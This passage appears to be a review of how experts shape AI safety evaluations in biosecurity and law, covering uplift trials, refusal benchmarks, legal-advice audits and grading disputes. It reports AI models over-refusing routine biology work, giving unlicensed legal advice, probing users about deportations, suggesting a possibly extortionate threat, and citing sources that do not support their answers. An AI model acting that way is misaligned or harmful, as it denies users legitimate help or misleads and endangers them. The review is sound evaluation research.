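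In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red teaming (in which people play the attacker) and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, then tested whether each prompt could reveal uplift and checked its quality. This left 1,010 prompts in the final dataset.

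A prompt passed the uplift test if a person with ordinary search tools could not easily answer it. The information might be missing from the web, need further analysis or take hours to collect, or a search might return a wrong answer. So a model that only repeats easily found facts should do poorly on these prompts, though it can do well on WMDP. The test measures how hard a question is to look up, which can change as the web changes. It doesn't measure how much better a person does with the model.

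### One set of ratings, several verdicts

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the dataset on one unnamed, openly available model. The model refused about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefense and terrorist operations rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer.

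Each expert rated between 200 and 400 answers, so a typical answer received three to six sets of ratings. The team took the median on each scale, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recomputed the median. This rule could discard the rating of the one expert who noticed a danger, although it changed the medians by less than 2%. The paper does not report inter-rater reliability.

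The team set two thresholds on the ten-point scales, 6 for a cautious developer and 8 for one more tolerant of risk. It also combined the scales in different ways.

| Answers that count as worrying | Cautious threshold | Tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Dangerous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Dangerous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The share of worrying answers therefore ranges from 1% to nearly 48%, based on the same ratings of the same answers. A separate breakdown by category gives 76% to 94% for the middle row at the cautious threshold, but the figure cannot exceed about 60%, because only 42.3% of answers were complete enough and 17.8% dangerous enough.

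Ackerman and colleagues turned the percentages into letter grades and averaged them. The model got a B+ at the cautious threshold and an A− at the tolerant one, and they concluded that it posed a relatively low risk. However, the grades match the paper's conversion table only if its "risk averse" and "risk tolerant" columns are swapped. With the columns as labeled, the cautious grade would be about a C+ or a C, and the paper suggests a C as one possible point for a developer to stop a release. It is unclear whether the mistake is in the table or the grades, but the clerical choice of which column to use, made after the experts had finished, could have decided the outcome.

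The pilot can't show whether involving experts changed the safety conclusion. It tested only one model, so it couldn't rank models. It also didn't compare the result with that model's WMDP score or with its result on a version of the dataset built without experts. To find out, a team could have experts and non-experts write prompts for the same 117 tasks, then have one panel rate several models' answers to both sets.

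### Pairing harmless and hazardous requests

A model may refuse many dangerous requests only because it refuses biology requests in general. To test for this, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of tasks, all written by a team of 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published research but often contain alarming words such as "toxin". The 46 hazardous tasks are fictional requests that look ordinary until someone examines the attached data.

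Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both kinds of task. They would have ranked as the safest models on a test with only hazardous tasks and as the least useful for research on a test with only routine ones.

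Refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks rise together across the configurations, with a correlation of 0.91. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so in an equal mix of the two, a request it refused was more likely to be harmless than hazardous. A developer who saw only the 62% might take it as evidence that the safeguards detect hazardous requests.

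The pairing also helps locate the source of the refusals. Most came from company filters that block a request before the model begins to work on it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The filters seem to react to the wording of a request more than to the biology in the attached files.

The experts' writing choices made that result more likely. They kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks but used many in the routine ones, so a filter that looks for such words was bound to do badly. The same filter might stop a careless attacker who asks in plain language. Writing each task in both alarming and neutral words would separate the effect of the wording from that of the hazard.

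A failure to refuse can also mean that the model didn't understand the data. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the requests instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But the routine tasks showed that this change also had a drawback. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of them, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked.

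These tasks seem hard to write without expertise, since a writer has to understand biological data to hide a hazard in it. But the benchmark does not determine how often a model should refuse. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists may reasonably have different limits.

### Biologists as the yardstick

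*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used experts to provide a human score for comparison. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can carry out three computer-based tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Software grades the results, so no one has to rate them.

The comparison group were biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming. Between 9 and 13 of them completed each task, with up to five hours and $200 per task. Their mean scores out of 1 were 0.33 for fragment design, 0.22 for the screening task and 0.20 for the robot task. Liu and colleagues reported that every model beat the median biologist on every task.

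The median is a low bar for fragment design, since the published mean and percentiles imply that about seven of the 12 biologists scored at or near zero, while five scored roughly 0.75 or more. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, well above the median but no better than those five, and no model outscored the best biologist on this task. If a developer required a model to be "as good as a capable expert" at fragment design instead of "better than the median expert", several models would miss the threshold or barely reach it. The choice would matter less on the robot task, where six of the eight models outscored every biologist. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also outscored every biologist on the screening task.

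The task also favored the models. A biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool, but the study required participants to write a program, and some of the experts' errors were coding errors. SecureBio, a nonprofit where most of the benchmark's creators work, suggests in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the screening task may be more relevant to biosecurity, because it requires biological creativity and people were most competitive on it. SecureBio also cautions that the results do not show that AI has made biological weapons easier to develop.

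The scores exclude refusals, which makes sense in a test of ability but can mislead a reader who wants to know how a released product behaves. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score for fragment design on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused more than half. On the screening task, three of the eight models refused every attempt and a fourth refused over 90%, so the claim that every model beat the median rests on the other four. A safety team needs both the scores and the refusal rates, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

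### Two early trials and their grading scales

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a randomized trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants completed five written tasks, usually in about three hours in total. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and a ten-point rubric. One expert graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the grades.

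Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI noted that the difference would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome. Such corrections make false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI pointed out that in a safety test, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

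Under the rubric, participants who missed an early step got no points for later steps in that part of the task, because a real attempt would already have failed. The score can therefore fail to reflect help with a later step. OpenAI also treated 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift".

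The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version, so the larger gain among biologists does not show that experts benefit more.

RAND, a policy research organization, gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a fictional attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

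These experts scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, followed by the one who had given the highest. All the experts then submitted final scores. The teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not assist with planning such an attack. The published statistics are also roughly compatible with a true benefit of 0.8 points, so the exercise could not rule out a modest uplift.

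Discussion lowered the plans' scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured effect of the models. One extra team, made up of people highly experienced with language models, finished too late for its plan to be discussed. The plan scored 5.24, the highest of 15, but subtracting half a point would have put it below another team's 5.11. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, but they couldn't test that explanation because there was no similar team with only the internet.

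The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and security scores, which heavily penalizes a plan that is weak in one of them. One team with a model scored 4.50 for security operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. This rule makes sense if an attack needs both parts to work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Written plans do not show whether someone could carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run in the summer of 2025. One group used the internet alone, and the other also used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, using safe stand-ins for steps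 in producing a virus.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without models (6.6%). Laboratory measurements determined success, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Disagreement between graders was therefore much less of a problem than in the earlier trials, but the result still depended on choices about what to count.

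The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The central tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested, while growing cells was easier. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Because experts misjudged the tasks' difficulty during design, a finding of no difference was much less informative.

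Other analyses suggest some benefit. At growing cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker evidence, because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 smaller steps.

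In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate supports the conclusion that a very large benefit was unlikely with those models under those conditions. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that models don't help novices, which a reader might draw from the main outcome alone.

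### Later trials and the choice of threshold

More recent trials also show how much the verdict depends on the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) set several thresholds in advance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The biological test exceeded two of them, which required at least 10% of ratings to be at expert level and at least 70% of red teams to have one qualifying conversation. But it did not meet the study's core test for uplift or its thresholds for the likelihood of a successful attack, so the verdict was no material biological uplift. A developer using only the two thresholds that were exceeded would have had to treat the same evidence as a warning.

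The choice of comparison can matter just as much to what a trial shows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants wrote plans with help from either Beam, a model awaiting release, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Scores did not differ significantly between the two models, and one result was a clear outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But similar scores can't by themselves show that neither model helps, because both might help much more than the internet does. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available.

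Some published thresholds are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg examined Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people with only the internet scored 25% and the company treated a fivefold improvement as a significant additional risk. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold, and no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, so Ho and Berg could not tell whether the threshold had this flaw.

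They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards as a precaution. The company's stated reason was that it could no longer rule out the risk, a claim that requires much weaker evidence than the claim that the risk exists. An inconclusive trial can therefore support a decision to add safeguards or to go without them, depending on whether the developer must show that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

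### Did high scores predict uplift?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. Models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer, like the physicians who left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

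The laboratory trial found no effect as large. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, and leading models had already scored higher. High benchmark scores did not guarantee a large increase in completed laboratory work.

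The 4.16 measures accuracy on a computer, while the 1.42 measures success at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, with results broken down by users' skill level.

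Anterola and colleagues compared benchmark scores with uplift results for models released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. VCT scores rose from about 30% to 38% and then 52%. The matching uplift results were no significant effect, a 1.97-fold improvement in written protocols, and a "modest" effect. These results can't establish a trend, because the trials measured different things. The first comparison also pairs a 2024 model's score with RAND's exercise, which used 2023 models.

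A proper test would randomly assign novices to several models with different benchmark scores and give them all the same tasks. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely among models, so the results can't show whether the highest-scoring model helped most.

### Missing skill, or a weak trial

One explanation for the gap is that the questions do not test practical skill. Benchmarks such as VCT use expert vocabulary and supply the facts needed to answer, while a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models also became less confident in them over the eight weeks. If this explanation is right, adding harder written questions would not fix the benchmark, because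 they would not test practical skill either.

The trial may instead have been too weak to detect the uplift predicted from the questions. It had low statistical power, a determined attacker could practice for longer than eight weeks, and the models are now more than a year old. Participants had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Ho and Berg add that a laboratory trial can overstate the risk, because it gives participants a working laboratory that a real attacker would have to find or build. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials.

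*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, so missing hand skills were not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, newer models could provide more uplift even to people who are no better at laboratory work. But accuracy measures the model's performance, and only another trial can show whether more accurate advice leads to more completed tasks.

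Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the same organization, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells with only the internet, but about 94% of participants across both groups combined failed to complete the central sequence. SecureBio also develops biosecurity benchmarks, including VCT and ABC-Bench, so it has a stake in whether high scores are taken as a warning.

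A future trial could help separate the explanations by adding a third group of novices, who would receive correct instructions written by experts for the same harmless stand-in tasks. If this group also failed, the main obstacle would be practical skill. If it succeeded where people with models failed, the main obstacle would be the quality of the models' advice. Experts would have to write and check the instructions before the trial began, and researchers would need a larger pilot to find tasks that are neither too easy nor nearly impossible.

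In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a grant to Stephen Turner and colleagues to study directly how well benchmark scores track what people can do in a biology laboratory.

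## Legal datasets, product tests and re-examined claims

Legal evaluators can often check an answer against a statute or a court ruling, which biosecurity evaluators seldom can. Even so, no experiment in law appears to isolate one stage of an evaluation and show whether expert involvement there changes a safety conclusion. The closest is a Polish examination graded by both experts and a language model, but it measured competence, not safety. For the other stages, the evidence shows what experts contributed but not what the result would have been without them.

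### Where legal information becomes legal advice

A team testing whether a chatbot gives unsafe legal advice first has to decide what counts as advice. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, held workshops on this question with 12 attorneys and eight law professors, students and researchers. The workshops used 33 requests for help from an online forum and an attorney's practice. Each expert picked a few cases, chose among seven kinds of response, ranging from a refusal or a bare warning to a recommendation for a specific action, and explained the choice.

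Most of the experts wanted the chatbot to give relevant legal information without applying it to the user's situation. For example, it could say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but telling a user that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could count as drunk driving would be a legal opinion. They also didn't want it to recommend a step, predict who will win or weigh risks against rewards. These rules are specific enough for a rater to apply. The experts also named factors that should affect the response, such as where the user lives and whether important facts are missing. One pointed out that people can often act on legal advice themselves, for instance by firing an employee, whereas medical treatment usually requires a professional.

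Cheong and colleagues did not turn the rules into a test, and their experts reached little consensus on how a chatbot should respond. Experts who used AI more were more open to tailored answers, so a panel of frequent users would probably have set a more permissive standard.

LegalBench, a widely used legal benchmark, measures legal reasoning ability. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) started with 44 tasks based on a method law schools teach: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark to 162 tasks in six categories, with legal academics and practitioners among the designers. Readers can use the categories to see which kind of reasoning a model gets wrong, which they couldn't learn from a single examination score. But a model that applies a rule correctly may still answer a question it should have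 referred to a lawyer.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built a test of the line between information and advice as courts have drawn it. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to another person's situation. The researchers collected 65 cases about people accused of breaking this rule, in fields such as immigration and foreclosure. For each case, they described the customer's problem in the first person, wrote three successive requests for help that the court had reserved for lawyers, and wrote a rubric based on the judge's reasoning. One of the two main writers had a law degree, and the other had finished the first year of law school.

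Across 23 models, 58.4% of responses contained legal advice by this standard, ranging from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Every model failed because the rule allows no advice, and labeling errors are very unlikely to change that conclusion. The ranking is less certain because an LLM judge labeled the responses, and its agreement with the two writers (kappas of 0.62 and 0.59) was lower than their agreement with each other (0.78).

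Do-Not-Answer, an older safety benchmark, also covers legal advice, but GPT-4 wrote its legal prompts. Neither the prompts nor the scoring separates legal advice from legal information. Escher and colleagues did not compare the same models' results on both benchmarks, so it is unknown how the court-based design affects model rankings.

Stating where the user lived raised the rate of advice for 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. The share of responses that suggested seeing a lawyer or a legal aid organization fell by a median of 12.6 points from the first request to the second. A test with only one message would therefore make chatbots look more cautious than they are in a longer conversation. Part of the drop may come from the kind of help requested later, such as drafting a document.

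### Questions from people who had not read the policy

*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) introduced PrivacyQA, a dataset about the privacy policies of 35 mobile apps. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and people with legal training marked the relevant parts of each policy. The paper reports more than 3,500 expert annotations.

The crowdworkers did not have to read the policies. According to *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021), this made their questions more realistic and varied than those in PolicyQA, a larger dataset that pairs each of its 25,017 questions with a passage from a policy. Every PolicyQA question therefore has an answer, whereas someone who has not read a policy may ask about something it never mentions, leaving the expert with nothing to mark.

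Such questions are useful in a safety test because a chatbot that invents a reassuring answer when the policy doesn't address the question could lead someone to share private information. PolicyQA cannot reveal this fault. Lay writers may therefore improve coverage, and the bacterial-threat benchmark included non-experts for the same reason. Labeling still requires legal knowledge, because a lay reader could easily overlook a clause in unfamiliar language or mistake a vague one for an answer.

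The two datasets differ in other ways too, and neither has a matching set of questions written by lawyers. The comparison supports having lay people write questions when realism matters, but it doesn't show that their questions would change which model looks safest.

### Real cases that do not support the answer

Companies have advertised their legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", or made-up information. The tools search a legal database and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions. The researchers had registered the questions with an outside organization beforehand, to guard against picking ones that the tools got wrong.

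Graders with legal expertise first decided whether each answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether the cited sources supported it. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

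| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

A law firm that allowed hallucinations in at most 25% of all answers would accept Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. If it applied the same limit to complete answers only, it would accept just Lexis+ AI.

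The definition of a hallucination matters even more. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim that could be true if every link led to a real document. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on a California ruling that had allowed some car searches without a warrant, and cited in support a later case that had overturned it. Both cases exist, so a grader who checked only for that would have passed the answer. Magesh and colleagues argue that, by such a standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation ruling, in every answer and still be free of hallucinations.

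The rates in the table combine false answers with true answers that cite the wrong source, so they don't show how much the miscited answers added. Many of the published examples misstate what a court decided and would be errors even if the grader ignored the citations. Most of the difference between these rates and the companies' claims may therefore come from counting false statements at all.

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and said that it promised hallucination-free links, "not perfection". Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research, so the first published results covered only its other product, Ask Practical Law AI. That product searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of the full body of law. Thomson Reuters granted access after those results appeared. Magesh and colleagues then found that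 the Westlaw tool answered more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

The grading was fairly reliable. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original labels and matched them on 85.4% (kappa = 0.77). But an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, which put longer answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

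No lay people graded the same answers, so the study can't measure what legal expertise added. It probably added a good deal, because graders often had to read the cited case and know which courts can overrule which. One answer from the Westlaw tool included the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

### How often legal experts agree

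Legal raters agree much less when they interpret a text without such specific criteria. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied particular articles of law without citing them. They agreed on 66.6% of the items, for a kappa of 0.33, and a third expert decided the other 339. Because the labels were yes or no, one expert disagreed with each of those 339 labels. A model marked wrong on one of them may agree with that expert.

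Agreement also depends on the question. For *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts rated simulated mediations. Their kappa was 0.61 for the risk that a dispute would go to court but only 0.34 for how satisfied the parties were. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether simplified legal sentences had kept their legal meaning, and their alpha was 0.10. Two of the five regularly disagreed with the other three, which suggests the two groups applied different standards.

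More experienced lawyers don't necessarily agree more with one another. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) had three groups look for issues in contracts. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent answers, senior lawyers scored 0.72, junior lawyers 0.77 and outsourced legal staff 1.00. The outsourced staff may have followed the same checklist, while the senior lawyers may have noticed different risks. A team that chose labelers for consistency would have picked the outsourced staff, the group with the least legal seniority.

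Clearer instructions can help annotators agree. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators classifying passages from US Supreme Court opinions agreed more once they had a chart that broke the decision into a series of questions. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), trained research assistants reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether a court had reasoned formalistically, and a co-author with a legal background settled every disagreement. The same paper notes that many studies of legal text use only one annotator or don't report agreement. Readers of those studies cannot tell whether a second lawyer would have given the same labels, or whether the models would have ranked the same with different labels.

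### A Polish examination with two sets of grades

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared official examiners with an LLM judge. Three models took the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in the same fictional case. The examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the drafts, and GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Candidates needed 50 out of 100 points to pass.

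| Model | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed under the committee's grading but passed under GPT-4o's. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave each model 0 out of 30 points and GPT-4o gave each 28. Even the committee thought at first that the drafts were legally sound, and found the invented and misapplied provisions only on closer reading.

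In the earlier finance experiment, a reference answer from a person made LLM judges much more accurate. A reference answer did not prevent the inflated grades here, perhaps because a judgment contains many separate claims that a single one can't settle. Raina and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the Greek bar examination in which LLM judges matched experts only when their rubrics pointed to specific passages in answers that experts had marked up.

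The study had only three drafts and one judge model, which is now old, and the committee probably knew it was grading machines. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points. The order of the top two models is less certain. According to Karp and colleagues, the committee criticized Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. These criticisms can't both be right. GPT-4.1 scored eight points higher than Claude on the construction of the judgment, more than its overall lead of seven points.

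An LLM judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and marked 72% correct, while an LLM judge accepted 62%. A developer that required 70% would have passed the model using the human grades and failed it using the LLM judge's. The graders had the official answers and the relevant laws, and they agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). The paper argues that having these materials made specialized legal training unnecessary. That is plausible for questions with a clear official answer, but the graders' labels can't show whether lawyers would have been stricter.

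Other comparisons fall between these two. Four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), and their agreement with the LLM judge on the predicted outcome had a kappa of 0.45. Their ratings of the writing and reasoning correlated with the judge's at 0.45 to 0.77. The paper calls the alignment robust, but at the lower end of that range the experts and the judge could still disagree on many individual cases.

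If a team used ordinary users' preferences to label the better legal advice, a chatbot could outrank a lawyer whether or not its advice was safe. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's but still favored the model's.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In 2023, researchers led by Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito announced that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. The score was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) re-examined the claim that the score was near the 90th percentile.

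GPT-4's 90th-percentile rank came from comparing it with people who took the examination in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were retaking it, and repeat takers tend to score lower than other candidates. GPT-4's rank fell when Martínez used other comparison groups. The figures for July candidates come from Tech Brew (2024), and the last two rows come from a summary, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*.

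| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole examination | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | |
| July candidates | 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last row is the relevant one for judging whether GPT-4 writes as well as a licensed lawyer, and it supports a very different answer than the 90th-percentile figure does. The questions, answers and grades are the same in every row. Martínez has a law degree, but this correction depended mainly on knowing who takes the examination in February.

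Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned whether its essay score was valid. According to Fast Company Middle East, the original team graded the essays by comparing them with good answers by candidates in Maryland, instead of using the guidelines of the organization that writes the examination.

Whether GPT-4 passed depends on its grades, not on the comparison group. If the multiple-choice score is right, GPT-4 would have missed Arizona's pass mark only if its essay score was more than 24 points too high. The percentile was therefore much easier to overturn than the pass. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion.

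Both claims are about capability. Even a correct percentile would not show how often GPT-4 gives a person harmful legal advice.

### What four attorneys added at the end

Escher and colleagues brought in outside experts only after finishing their benchmark and running the models. Four attorneys who specialized in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury each reviewed ten conversations. They saw the rubrics and the researchers' labels, and commented on whether the labels were right and on the quality of the advice.

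The yes-or-no label could not record the most serious problems they described. Chatbots did not ask people injured in car accidents about neurological symptoms, although clients often mention only their broken bones. Chatbots also explained how to stop a foreclosure sale without finding out whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house. One recommended threatening to report an insurer to the state regulator, which an attorney said might be considered extortion.

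Chatbots receive the same label whether their advice is sound or dangerous, so the model that gives advice least often may not do the least harm. Escher and colleagues did not turn the attorneys' comments into scores, and 40 conversations would be too few to rank 23 models. To find out whether the attorneys' judgments would change the ranking, they could write a rubric from the comments and have attorneys apply it to a larger sample of the existing responses.

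In one case, the researchers did extend an attorney's comment to the rest of the data. The immigration attorney noticed a chatbot asking a user about overstayed visas, arrests and past removals from the country, although a conversation with a chatbot lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer. They then searched the other responses for similar questions and found that six more models had asked whether the user or a relative had ever been deported. The late review could uncover this problem because the conversations were long enough for it to appear.

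The attorneys wanted chatbots to ask more questions, but they objected to some questions, such as asking an immigrant about a past deportation. Some of the experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops raised the same concern. A rubric that rewarded every follow-up question would give a chatbot credit for asking about the deportation.
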